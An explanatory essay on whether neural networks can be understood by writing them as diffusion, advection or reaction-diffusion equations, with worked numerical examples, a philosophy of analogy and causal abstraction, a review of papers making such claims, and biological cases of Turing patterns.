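# Explaining neural networks by physical analogy: diffusion, reaction-diffusion and related equations

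## Background: diffusion, reaction-diffusion and neural networks

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple steps. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and the largest networks have trillions of them. An automatic procedure called training sets the weights, so a person can read every number in a network and still not know why it produces the output it does. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain why. Some researchers write a network's computation as an equation that physicists already understand, most often one for the spreading of heat or for chemicals that react as they spread. They hope that what physicists know about the equation will help explain the network.

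### Heat in a rod

Take a thin metal rod, warm in the middle and cold at both ends. Every point of the rod has a temperature at every moment. A quantity of this kind, with a value at each point of a space, is a field, and u(x, t) is the usual way to write its value at position x and time t. A partial differential equation (PDE) relates the change of a field in time to its variation in space. For heat in the rod the equation is

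∂u/∂t = D ∂²u/∂x²

The left side is the rate at which the temperature at a point changes. The term ∂²u/∂x² measures how sharply the temperature profile curves there. It is negative where the point is warmer than the average of its near neighbours and positive where it is colder. Warm points therefore cool and cold points warm up, which flattens the profile. This process is called diffusion, and the coefficient D, which is large for copper and small for wood, sets its speed. Diffusion removes fine detail first, and rods with very different starting temperatures develop similar profiles over time.

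If the heat sits in a fluid that flows through a pipe at speed c, the flow also carries the warm patch along. That takes an extra term:

∂u/∂t = −c ∂u/∂x + D ∂²u/∂x²

The new term, −c ∂u/∂x, describes advection. On its own, it would shift the whole profile sideways at speed c without changing its shape. In more complicated settings, c and D vary with position.

Some quantities also change where they are, without any exchange with their neighbours. Bacteria in a dish spread out, but they also multiply. A reaction term R(u), which depends only on the value at the point itself, covers this:

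∂u/∂t = −c ∂u/∂x + D ∂²u/∂x² + R(u)

For the bacteria, a common choice is R(u) = k u (1 − u), which gives growth at rate k while the population is sparse and no growth once u reaches 1. Dropping the flow term leaves a reaction-diffusion equation. Reaction can counteract the levelling effect of diffusion. Alan Turing showed in 1952 that two chemicals that react with each other and spread at different speeds can turn a nearly uniform mixture into spots or stripes. Reaction-diffusion equations can behave in so many ways that calling a system "reaction-diffusion" predicts little unless R is also specified.

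### One step of diffusion by hand

A computer cannot store a temperature for each of infinitely many points. It stores values at evenly spaced grid points and moves time forward in finite steps, a replacement known as discretisation. The simplest rule for diffusion is

new value = own value + r × (left neighbour − 2 × own value + right neighbour)

where r combines D with the size of the time step and the distance between grid points. Suppose that five points hold the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and that r is 0.2. The middle point becomes 1 + 0.2 × (0 − 2 + 0) = 0.6. Each point beside it becomes 0 + 0.2 × (0 − 0 + 1) = 0.2. The end points have only zeros around them and stay at 0. After one step the rod holds 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0. After another, with zeros assumed beyond the ends, it holds 0.04, 0.24, 0.44, 0.24, 0.04. The peak sinks and the total stays at 1.

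A step that is too large gives results that neither real heat nor the exact solution of the equation would produce. With r at 0.6, the middle point would drop to −0.2, colder than anything in the rod at the start, and the values would swing more widely with further steps. The discretisation causes this, so a computation can have the form of a diffusion step and still be unstable.

Collecting the terms of the rule gives a shorter version: 0.2 times the left neighbour, plus 0.6 times the own value, plus 0.2 times the right neighbour. These three coefficients, with the points they apply to, form a stencil. For all five points at once, they fill a square table in which each row holds the coefficients for one new value:

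```
0.6  0.2  0    0    0
0.2  0.6  0.2  0    0
0    0.2  0.6  0.2  0
0    0    0.2  0.6  0.2
0    0    0    0.2  0.6
```

Advection makes the stencil lopsided. With weights of 0.25 for the left neighbour, 0.6 for the point itself and 0.15 for the right neighbour, the same starting values become 0, 0.15, 0.6, 0.25, 0. The heat has spread as before, and its centre has moved a tenth of a grid space to the right. A reaction doesn't involve neighbours, so the computer adds it separately at each point.

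### The parts of a neural network

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before and computes a new list, and each number in the new list is a hidden unit. To compute one hidden unit, the layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, subtracts a constant (the bias) and passes the result through a fixed function, the activation function. Succi (2025), in *A note on the physical interpretation of neural PDE's*, writes this as

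new list = f(W × old list − b)

where W is the table of weights, b the list of biases and f the activation function. Put the table of the diffusion step in place of W, set the biases to zero and let f return its input unchanged, and this layer turns 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 into 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0. The arithmetic is identical. *Deep Neural Networks as Discrete Dynamical Systems* (2026) makes the same identification for diffusion with advection, whose discrete form is a table with non-zero weights only on the diagonal and directly beside it, hence at most three per unit.

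Ordinary layers have no such restriction, so each unit can use every number in the previous layer. By Succi's count, a network of 100 layers with 1,000 units each has 100 million weights. If each unit had only three weights, the network would have about 300,000.

Without the activation function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single multiplication by one large table. A widely used activation function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Another, tanh, is nearly proportional to its input when the input is small and levels off when it is large. The activation function can be compared to the reaction term because it acts on each unit separately.

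Training usually starts from random weights. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The training procedure changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. The procedure has no bias toward tables of weights that look like stencils unless the designers build one in. Designers partly do this in image networks by using convolutions, which apply the same small set of weights at every position. The diffusion stencil is a convolution, and its neighbouring positions are adjacent in the image.

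Many modern networks also have residual connections, through which a layer adds its result to its input. The diffusion rule above has the same form, since it adds a change to the old value. Because of this similarity, some researchers treat a network's depth as time and each layer as one short time step.

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token by a list of numbers. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks that alternate between two operations. In attention, each token receives a weighted average of information from other tokens, with positive weights that add up to one. A layer of hidden units then works on each token by itself. The weights in a stencil depend on where the points lie, whereas the network computes its attention weights afresh for every text from the content of the tokens, so that a word can draw most heavily on another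 word several pages back. (Succi uses "transformer" in a looser sense, for any network whose layers all have the same size.)

### What interpretability asks

Interpretability covers at least three questions. The first is why a network gave a particular output, and the answer points to something in the input, such as a word in the request or a patch of the image. The second is how the network produced that output, and the answer names the units and weights that carry out the computation. The third is what the network tends to do over many inputs. For the rod, the first answer is that someone held a flame to it near the left end a minute ago, and the second is that each point exchanges heat with its neighbours. The third is that differences in temperature even out, which does not tell us where the flame was.

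The search for mechanisms is called mechanistic interpretability. In a 2021 paper on transformers, Elhage and colleagues compared it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. testingthewaters (2026) quotes that comparison in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post adds a practical test, that an explanation should help us predict what a model will do in a new situation better than we could by reading the prompt alone.

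Most work on explaining neural networks does not use physics. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists the usual tools. Many researchers look for features, patterns of internal activity that stand for a concept. They extract them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the activity as a sum of a few patterns from a large stock. A probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept in the activity, and a lens translates the activity of a middle layer into words. Other researchers trace circuits, small groups of connected units that together perform a task. For *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, OpenAI researchers trained networks with only a few dozen connections per unit and found small, understandable circuits for simple behaviours. Two leading teams have given up complete reverse engineering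 as their main aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team would work directly on practical safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's team has made a similar turn, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months, partly because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

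In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay that reopened the question of how hard neural networks are to understand. Researchers had largely stopped studying single hidden units, or neurons, because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, in an image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues that the field misread such cases. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. They estimated that roughly 90 per cent of these halves have one main function and about 7 per cent have two related ones, while 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the figures shift with the thresholds. According to Newsroom America's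 *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings is understood.

Later measurements support Cammarata's claims about single neurons more than those about whole networks. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion paper, describes neurons as sparse and predictable, meaning in part that only a few of them matter for any one token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models. In each of the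 four families of conventional models tested, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token, but the number needed still grew. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, so even if each neuron is readable, there are still many to interpret in a large model.

### The claim and the main doubt

Cammarata recommends treating each neuron and circuit differently, according to its role and depth. A physical equation would instead describe all the units together with one law and a few coefficients. Succi claims that the weights around each unit amount to a local rescaling, a speed of propagation and a diffusion coefficient, and that this gives the weight table a transparent physical meaning. Zakariaei's 2026 University of British Columbia thesis, *Neural networks through the lens of partial differential equations*, by contrast, builds networks from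 diffusion, reaction and advection steps, so their trained parameters are physical coefficients from the outset.

The main doubt is whether hidden units have neighbours in the way that points on a rod do. The hidden units of an ordinary layer have no order, and shuffling them along with their weights changes none of the outputs, so it is unclear what a speed or rate of spreading from one unit to the next would mean. Succi himself regards the direct translation as practical for data that fill a low-dimensional space, and turns to other techniques for sparse, high-dimensional data.

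## Four ways a network can correspond to an equation

A researcher who writes that a network "is" a diffusion equation may have built the network to solve the equation, proved that networks approach the equation as they grow very large, fitted the equation's coefficients to recorded activity, or noticed that the two look alike. Each of these correspondences needs different evidence and supports different conclusions.

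In a correspondence by construction, the designer builds each layer from the discretised equation, and the program code is the evidence. If every layer computes the diffusion step used for the rod, and training can change only its coefficient r, then the layer performs that step on every input, both before and after training. Theorems about the discretised equation hold exactly as long as training keeps r in the range they assume, which is no higher than 0.5 for this step. The designer still can't infer from the equation why the trained network labels one image a cat and another a dog.

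In a correspondence in a limit, a network provably approaches a solution of the equation as the number of layers, units or tokens grows. The match is only approximate for any actual network. The proof depends on conditions, for instance that each layer changes its input less as the total number of layers increases. Applying the result to a particular trained network requires measuring whether it meets the conditions and estimating the error that remains at its actual size.

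For a fitted description, a researcher records a trained network's activity and finds the coefficients that make an equation best reproduce it. A close match to the data used for the fit proves little. To test the equation, the researcher checks it against activity left out of the fit and compares it with another description that has as many adjustable numbers. If the equation passes, it can be used to predict activity for inputs like those in the recordings. Its predictions may not hold if the network is altered, because an equation can match the activity without capturing its causes.

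A resemblance is a likeness in form or behaviour without a derivation or a fit to support it. For example, stripes in a picture of a network's weights may look like a zebra's stripes, which a reaction-diffusion equation may explain. This likeness is a reason to look for a derivation or a fit, but it supports no prediction about the network until one is found.

### What carries over from one subject to another

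In the 1960s the philosopher of science Mary Hesse distinguished formal from material analogy. Two subjects are formally analogous if they share a structure, so that the same equations describe both, with different quantities. They are materially analogous if they share properties, such as what they consist of or how they work. A formal analogy can be enough for a strict inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of the equations for an ideal fluid, which also describe the stresses in a twisted structure. Within the limits of the idealisation, an engineer can therefore calculate a stress in a planned building by measuring the flow of water through pipes, even though water and steel share few properties.

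The diffusion equation links at least four subjects in this way. It describes heat in a rod, dye in still water and a crowd of random walkers who each step left or right on the toss of a coin. After a change of variables, it also describes the price of a stock option in the Black-Scholes model, a standard model in finance. Any theorem about the equation holds for all four. One theorem is that the width of an initially narrow peak doubles when the elapsed time quadruples. The option's counterpart to the peak is the sharp corner in its payoff on the expiry date. Before that date, the corner is rounded over a range of share prices (on a logarithmic scale) that doubles when the remaining time quadruples.

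The causes differ. Water molecules knock the dye about, whereas the walkers would spread even if they never touched one another. In the option, nothing spreads, and the equation averages over possible future share prices. The equation alone therefore doesn't show how to slow the spreading. Cooling the water would do it for the dye, shorter steps for the walkers, and a less volatile share price for the option. The same limit applies to networks. If differences between hidden units fade as the diffusion equation predicts, we know how fast they fade but still have to find out which weights are responsible.

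Hesse set out analogies as tables with one column for each subject. The economist John Maynard Keynes had already supplied names for the rows: a positive analogy is a known similarity, a negative analogy is a known difference, and a neutral analogy is a fact about the first subject that may or may not have a counterpart in the second. For the rod and the layers of an ordinary network, such a table might look like this:

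| Heat in a rod | Layers of an ordinary network | Analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Each new temperature is a weighted sum of old ones | Each hidden unit starts from a weighted sum of old values | positive |
| Each point has fixed neighbours | Hidden units have no order | negative |
| The same law holds at every moment | Each layer has its own weights | negative |
| Differences in temperature even out | Differences between units may or may not even out | neutral |

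Hesse called the connections between facts within one column vertical relations, and these determine how well the other rows support the inference in the last row. Temperatures in the rod even out because each point exchanges heat with its neighbours, but the hidden units have no neighbours. The weighted sum alone gives little reason to expect the same evening out in the network.

Philosophers have not found a general formula for telling good analogies from bad ones. John Norton argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that the simplest rule, inferring further similarities from known ones, fails because it allows too many inferences. Bartha (2020) agrees with Norton that no universal formal scheme exists.

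In *Structure-Mapping*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) argues that people using an analogy drop the attributes of single objects, keep the relations between objects, and prefer relations that belong to a connected system. When people compare an atom to the solar system, they carry over the fact that the sun is more massive than a planet, because mass is connected to attraction and orbits, but they drop the fact that the sun is hotter. Gentner distinguishes analogy from abstraction, such as "the atom is a central force system", which starts from a bare structure, so nothing has to be dropped. Gentner considers the explanatory power of a mere appearance match, such as a sunflower that looks like the sun, sharply limited, since it shares attributes but no relations.

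In these terms, "a network is like a cooling rod" is an analogy, and the reader has to work out which facts about rods don't apply to the network. "This layer computes a diffusion step" is an abstraction, which is easier to check because it is either true or false of the layer's arithmetic.

### The triviality objection

Even a true statement of this kind may be empty. Suppose that a layer turns a list of numbers z into a new list z′ by any rule F whatever:

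z′ = F(z)

Adding and subtracting z changes nothing:

z′ = z + (F(z) − z)

If we call the bracket G(z), the layer adds G(z) to its input. A computer does the same thing when it takes one step of size 1 in solving the equation dz/dt = G(z), where dz/dt is the rate at which z changes. G differs from layer to layer because each layer has its own F. Any network whose layers are all the same size can be rewritten this way, whether it is trained or random, so we learn nothing about a network by writing it as an equation.

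The equation need not behave like the layer. For example, the layer F(z) = −z reverses the sign of a single number. Then G(z) = F(z) − z = −2z, and the equation is dz/dt = −2z. Starting from 1, the layer outputs −1, but the equation's exact solution decays towards 0, reaching about 0.14 after one unit of time, and never becomes negative.

Physical vocabulary comes just as cheaply. Let a unit's new value be a × left neighbour + b × own value + c × right neighbour. Then, for any three weights at all,

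new value − own value = (a + b + c − 1) × own value − (a − c) × (right − left)/2 + (a + c)/2 × (left − 2 × own value + right)

The three terms on the right are a reaction, advection at speed a − c, and diffusion with coefficient (a + c)/2. The three weights and the three coefficients determine each other, so the translation neither loses nor adds information. For example, the arbitrary weights −0.5, 1.2 and 0.1 give a speed of −0.6 and a diffusion coefficient of −0.2. In a rod, a negative diffusion coefficient would mean that heat flows from cold points to warm ones.

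This objection applies to *Neural Partial Differential Equations*, in which Guo, Huang and Xu (2021) propose a family of PDEs as the fundamental equations of AI. They start from a reaction-diffusion equation in which x is a unit's position in its layer, t is the depth of the layer and the activation function supplies the reaction. They picture the signal as a wave passing through a thin, uneven film whose local properties set the diffusion coefficient. They write that this coefficient "may take any values", and then replace the diffusion stencil with three freely learned weights, which gives an ordinary convolution. To obtain a fully connected layer, they widen the stencil to cover the whole layer and give every unit in the next layer its own stencil, so the equation no longer depends on which units are neighbours. Guo and colleagues conclude that describing AI systems by such equations makes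 them explainable, but a network with random weights fits the description equally well. The proposal does provide a common notation for convolutional, fully connected and recurrent networks.

A defender of physical descriptions can reply that their content comes from restricting the coefficients. Similarly, any motion satisfies Newton's second law if the force can be chosen freely, but the law yields predictions once the force is specified, for example as gravity. For a network, one could require the diffusion coefficient to be positive and the same for all units and layers. A single number would then replace the 100 million weights in Succi's example, and a peak that grew from one layer to the next would refute the description. One could also use a looser restriction, such as letting the coefficient vary slowly with depth, but the more freedom the coefficients have, the less the description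 rules out. Causal abstraction, which matches a network to a simpler model by intervening on both, can also become trivial when the matching is unrestricted.

### Earlier claims and their assumptions

Three other papers, published between 2020 and 2024, make narrower claims than Guo and colleagues. The earliest, Rout's *Why Adversarial Interaction Creates Non-Homogeneous Patterns* (2020), concerns adversarial training, in which a generator network learns to produce realistic outputs while a discriminator network learns to tell them from real examples. Rout reported irregular patterns in the weights of a two-layer generator that did not arise when the generator learned from examples alone, and explained them using Turing's theory. In this account, time is training time, and each neuron corresponds to one of Turing's chemicals. The effect of the ordinary training error on the weights corresponds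 to reaction, and the effect of the discriminator corresponds to diffusion.

Rout calls the model "pseudo-reaction-diffusion" because its diffusion term doesn't depend on the difference between a point and its neighbours, as true diffusion does. Rout defends the analogy by noting that biologists trace many patterns to short-range positive and long-range negative feedback, and assigns these roles to the generator's own error and the discriminator, respectively. But the neurons have no distances between them, so "short" and "long" are metaphorical. Rout also proves upper bounds on how far the weights can move from their random starting values. The bound is constant without a discriminator and rises over time with one. A higher bound doesn't prove that the weights move further, and neither bound predicts the spacing of a pattern, which Turing's theory can predict from the reaction and diffusion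 rates. The proofs also require a fixed second layer and a hidden layer whose width grows at least as the seventh power of the number of training examples. The link to Turing remains a resemblance unless the model can predict a spacing that matches the observed one.

Predictive coding offers a much closer match. In this theory of the brain, each layer predicts the activity of the layer below it and corrects itself when the prediction fails. Faye, Fouilhé and VanRullen (2023), in *Mathematical derivation of wave propagation properties in hierarchical neural networks*, analysed a linear version, with no activation function and the same weights at every layer. In its simplest form the update is

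new value = α × layer below + (1 − α − λ) × own value + λ × layer above

where α is the strength of error correction from below and λ that of prediction from above. With α at 0.25 and λ at 0.15, this is the lopsided stencil that moved heat a tenth of a grid space per step along the rod. Activity now climbs a tenth of a layer per step, and spreads as it goes. The points on this rod are whole layers, which do have an order, so the objection about shuffling hidden units does not arise.

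Faye and colleagues then let the time step and the distance between layers shrink to zero. If α and λ differ, and the ratio of distance to time stays fixed, the spreading vanishes and only advection remains. If α equals λ, the activity has no preferred direction, and holding the ratio of squared distance to time fixed produces the heat equation. For layers of many units, they place the units in a row and connect each one to its counterparts in adjacent layers and to those counterparts' neighbours. The limit is then advection along the depth and diffusion across the width, and it is well behaved only if the diffusion coefficient is positive. Here the modellers' choice of connections, not training, determines which units in a layer are neighbours.

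Faye and colleagues warn that taking the continuous-time limit can change the system's behaviour. When the connections between layers are strong, the discrete system tends to be stable for low α and the continuous-time version for high α. And if α and λ add up to 1, the discrete system can show an oscillation that disappears in continuous time. They regard this oscillation as an artefact, which makes sense for a brain. In an artificial network that updates in steps, the oscillation would be real, and the continuous equation would not reproduce it.

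Wang, Bao and Shi (2024), in *Convection-Diffusion Equation*, chose a different space. Its points are all possible inputs, so that two nearly identical images lie close together, and the field u(x, t) is the score that a classifier gives to input x. At t = 0 the classifier is a simple one without hidden layers, and as t increases it develops into a deep network. They prove that the score then obeys

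∂u/∂t = v · ∇u + Σ σᵢⱼ ∂²u/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

where v shifts the pattern of scores through the space of inputs (convection is another word for advection) and σ blurs it.

The proof rests on six assumptions:

- If one starting classifier scores every input at least as high as another does, the networks that develop from them keep this order.
- Each stage depends on the previous stage alone.
- Mixing two starting classifiers and then adding layers gives the same result as adding the layers first, and a constant classifier stays constant.
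- The initial change at any point depends only on the classifier's value and derivatives there.
- Shifting the inputs slightly before the layers act, or after, makes little difference.
- A small increase in depth has a small effect.

These assumptions exclude negative diffusion, which would violate the first, and reaction terms, which would change constant classifiers. The last assumption is the most doubtful for trained networks, whose layers may make large changes. The v term alone describes an ordinary residual network, because the layers move each input to a new position and the final score depends on where it ends up. Averaging a network's predictions over random noise adds diffusion. But v and σ may vary with both input and depth, so v still contains nearly everything the network learned in training.

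Wang and colleagues also built a network with far less freedom, consisting of a small residual network followed by diffusion layers of equal strength that spread the scores between related examples. When they used it to sort scientific papers by topic, with citations as the links, 20 diffusion layers of strength 0.3 did about as well as 40 of strength 0.15. The diffusion equation implies roughly this, since for small steps only the total amount of diffusion matters. The result supports the equation as a description of the added layers, but it is not evidence that ordinary networks diffuse.

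Wang and colleagues anticipate the objection that their general equation cannot make networks interpretable because it has no usable exact solution. They reply that they mean the interpretability of the model itself, not of its results, and cite Maxwell's equations, which help physicists understand light even where nobody can solve them exactly. The comparison suits the six assumptions, which anyone can inspect and dispute, but it fits the coefficients less well. In empty space, the constants in Maxwell's equations are the same everywhere, whereas every trained network has its own v. For an image classifier, v is a function with one variable for each pixel value in the image.

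## When a matching equation is a faithful explanation

An equation with restricted coefficients can fail a test, but passing one does not make it an explanation. Suppose we clamp a metal rod between two blocks of ice, heat its middle, and then record the temperature there every minute. Before long the readings fall by the same fraction each minute. A curve fitted to them describes the cooling and can be extended to predict the next reading. If we then move the blocks so that only half as much rod lies between them, the old curve no longer predicts the readings. But we can work out from the diffusion equation that the warmth will fade four times as fast, because diffusion over half the distance takes a quarter of the time.

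An explanation of a neural network is faithful if it identifies which parts of the network produce a behaviour and correctly predicts what happens when someone changes those parts. Philosophers, interpretability researchers and biologists have each worked on how to check this.

### Whether the parts of a model must match parts of the mechanism

In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011), the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver argue that a model explains a phenomenon, rather than just redescribing it, only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. The model's variables should correspond to components or their properties, and the dependencies in its equations should correspond to causal relations between them. The diffusion equation for the rod meets this standard because its field, coefficient and curvature term each represent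 something in the metal.

One of their cases is the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model of finger movements. People who wag their two index fingers in alternation slip into moving them together once the tempo gets high enough. If φ is the difference in phase between the fingers, the model is

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Alternation corresponds to φ = 180 degrees, which is stable only while b/a is above 1/4. The ratio falls as the tempo rises, so the model predicts a sudden switch. But no term in the model stands for a nerve, a muscle or a brain region, so Kaplan and Craver hold that it doesn't explain the switch.

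Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein, also philosophers, defended the opposite view in 2008, that explanations of this dynamical kind are complete without an underlying mechanism. In favour of this view, the finger model predicts what a change of tempo will do as well as summarising data. Mechanists reply that predicting isn't explaining, as a barometer predicts storms without causing them. The two sides disagree less than they seem to if we ask which changes a model covers. The finger model covers changes of tempo but doesn't predict the effects of a damaged nerve.

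In *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), Robert Batterman and Collin Rice also defend models without realistic parts. They argue that some models explain because there is an account of why the details that distinguish one system from another don't affect large-scale behaviour. Diffusion is a good example. Random walkers may take steps of one fixed length or of many different lengths, but as long as the steps are independent, have no preferred direction and have the same average squared length, the crowd looks the same after thousands of steps. The proof of this explains why very different systems produce the same bell-shaped profile.

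Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, objects that Batterman and Rice can't account for why a minimal model explains the real system and not the reverse. He adds that their account risks becoming the one they reject, in which a model explains its target through features the two share.

Someone who can't say which hidden units are neighbours might still use the minimal-model defence and argue that a neural network's exact weights don't matter. That would require a proof, or a measurement showing, for instance, that ten networks trained from different random initial weights all have the same diffusion coefficient. Even then, the result would explain only a tendency that the ten networks share.

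### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) turns the demand for matching parts into a test of whether a simpler model faithfully interprets a network's weights and activation functions or is just a "just-so" story.

A simpler model is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the two agree. Comparing them requires a map that translates every state of the network into values of the model's variables. A researcher sets a variable of the model to some value and runs the model, then makes the corresponding change inside the network, runs the network and translates the result. The two outcomes must be the same for every intervention under consideration. People who study brains or the weather can rarely run this test, but a researcher can set any hidden unit in a neural network to any exact value.

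Take four hidden units and a layer that computes

h₁′ = 0.8 h₂ + 0.2 h₃
h₂′ = 0.8 h₁ + 0.2 h₄
h₃′ = 0.8 h₄ + 0.2 h₁
h₄′ = 0.8 h₃ + 0.2 h₂

Suppose someone proposes that this layer works like two containers exchanging heat. The high-level model has two variables, A for the average of h₁ and h₂ and B for the average of h₃ and h₄, with the rules

A′ = A + 0.2 (B − A)
B′ = B + 0.2 (A − B)

If the units start at 3, 1, 0, 0, then A is 2 and B is 0. The model predicts 1.6 and 0.4. The layer computes 0.8, 2.4, 0.6, 0.2, whose averages are also 1.6 and 0.4. We can then intervene to raise B to 4, which in the network means setting, for example, h₃ to 7 and h₄ to 1. The model now predicts 2.4 and 3.6, and the layer computes 2.2, 2.6, 1.4, 5.8, whose averages are the same. The two will agree for any values because the layer's new averages depend only on A and B, not on the individual units, so the two-container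 model is a causal abstraction of this layer.

If the first two rules are instead h₁′ = 0.8 h₂ + 0.4 h₃ and h₂′ = 0.8 h₁, then h₄ no longer influences the first pair. The two-container model still fits A′ perfectly if h₃ and h₄ are equal on every input in the recordings, but it is the wrong explanation because it gives h₄ an influence on A′ that it does not have. When h₃ is set to 7 and h₄ to 1 as before, A′ is 3.0, while the model predicts 2.4.

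Researchers usually take the inserted values from a run of the same network on another input, which Geiger and colleagues call an interchange intervention. They measure how good an approximate abstraction is by the share of trials in which the network's output then agrees with the model's prediction.

### The freedom in the map

Averaging two pairs of units is a simple map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map may be any reversible function of a layer's values, however complicated. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task, as far as interchange interventions can tell. The proof makes four further assumptions:

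- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
- Every layer preserves all information about the input.
- Every layer has, for each possible output, some state that leads to it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

The theorem holds because a sufficiently complicated map can run the algorithm itself. The hidden values still contain the whole input, so the map can recover it, run the algorithm on it and output hidden values that lead the network to the required answer.

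Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps for Pythia, a family of open language models. The task is to name the recipient in texts where one of two named people gives something to the other. The algorithm picks a name based on the order in which the names occur. With a flexible map, the match was perfect even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. A linear map, which can only form weighted sums of units, came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. The flexible map's match broke down when the names in the test texts differed from those in the texts used to train the map.

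Matching a network to a physical equation also requires a map from hidden values to a field with positions and neighbours. Fixing the equation's coefficients prevents researchers from rewriting arbitrary weights in physical terms, but freedom in choosing the map can still make the match uninformative. A classical theorem about differential equations shows that, near any state that is not at rest, a suitable smooth change of coordinates turns any smooth system into motion in a straight line at constant speed. A researcher who can choose the coordinates freely could therefore find steady transport in almost any network whose layers approximate continuous time.

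Sutter and colleagues give no general rule for how complicated a map may be. They suggest a linear map where there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly, and they emphasize testing on new inputs. For physical equations, it is often possible to use a stricter map that relies only on positions fixed before anyone looks at the trained weights, such as a pixel's position in an image or a layer's number. This prevents the result from being built into the coordinates.

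### Turing's mechanism

Biologists have spent decades testing whether a reaction-diffusion equation explains a pattern or only produces a similar one. Turing's mechanism involves two chemicals, an activator and an inhibitor. The activator promotes the production of both, and the inhibitor suppresses the activator and spreads faster.

The pattern starts when one spot in a nearly uniform mixture has, by chance, slightly more activator than its surroundings. The activator there makes more of itself and more inhibitor. Much of the inhibitor spreads sideways, so it can't stop the growth at the spot, but it suppresses the activator nearby. Further out, where little of this inhibitor arrives, another peak can grow. The result is a row of regularly spaced peaks.

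A small example shows where the spacing comes from. Let u and v be the departures of activator and inhibitor from their uniform levels, and suppose that, while these are small,

∂u/∂t = u − v + ∂²u/∂x²
∂v/∂t = 3u − 2v + 20 ∂²v/∂x²

Any small departure dies away without diffusion, or if both substances have a diffusion coefficient of 1. With coefficients of 1 and 20, ripples between about 7 and 26 units long grow and all others fade. Ripples about 12 units long grow fastest and set the initial spacing. Doubling both diffusion coefficients would widen the spacing to about 17 units. The mechanism thus predicts the effects of interventions, including how the spacing changes and that new peaks form where someone has destroyed old ones.

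### Stripes in flies, digits and fish

In the early embryo of the fruit fly, certain genes become active in seven evenly spaced stripes. Some mathematicians took the stripes as evidence of a reaction-diffusion system. But experiments showed that the embryo builds them by combining several concentration gradients, as *Studies of Turing pattern formation in zebrafish skin* (Kondo, Watanabe and Miyazawa, 2021) recounts. Separate stretches of DNA control different stripes of the gene *even-skipped*. For the second stripe, two proteins switch the gene on over a broad region and two others switch it off on either side of the stripe. When researchers attach the stretch of DNA for the second stripe to a marker gene, the marker appears only in that stripe. A simulation of Turing's equations could have reproduced all seven stripes, but it would have been the wrong explanation of how the embryo makes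 them.

The evidence for Turing's mechanism is stronger in fingers and toes. *Sonic Hedgehog Signaling in Limb Development* reports that digits still formed after experimenters separated the cells of early limb buds, mixed them and packed them back into the buds' outer layer. This suggests that the cells can organise themselves without relying on their original positions. *Hoxa13/Gli3* mutant mice grow more digits with less space between them, and some of the digits fork. *Periodic pattern formation during embryonic development* (2024) treats this as experimental evidence for a mechanism that sets the spacing between digits, since we would not expect this pattern if each digit had a separate instruction.

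Researchers have also proposed what the interacting parts are. *WNT signaling coordinately controls mouse limb bud outgrowth* (2025) tests a model in which BMP, a signalling protein, promotes the gene *Sox9* where digits form, and WNT, another signal, suppresses it between them. SOX9, the gene's product, keeps both signals out of the digits. Disabling a protein through which WNT acts supported the claim that the pattern depends on WNT, although some embryos died early and the disabling was incomplete. Simulations in *LimbNET* (2025) also reproduced more specific results from cell cultures, where *Sox9* activity rose around a bead soaked in BMP, while a bead soaked in WNT lowered the activity nearby and raised it further away. Researchers are still considering other models of digit formation, including a mechanical one.

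Zebrafish stripes allow the most direct interventions because the pattern can regrow in an adult. In experiments that Kondo and colleagues review, researchers erased two black stripes with a laser. The stripes below moved into the gap and kept their normal spacing, as they did in simulations of Turing's equations. In another experiment, the fish lost its pigment cells and grew them back. On the tail fin, the new stripes formed a labyrinth with the old spacing but no fixed direction, so the skin had not stored each stripe's position.

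Laser experiments also showed that black and yellow cells kill each other at close range, and that black cells need distant yellow cells to survive. These interactions have the form that Turing's mechanism requires, with self-promotion nearby and inhibition further away. But the cells signal through protrusions rather than diffusing substances, with short protrusions for the close interaction and long ones for the distant one. *Self-organizing spots get under your skin* adds that diffusion models misrepresent how a cell's influence changes with distance, because a diffusing signal is strongest at its source and fades gradually.

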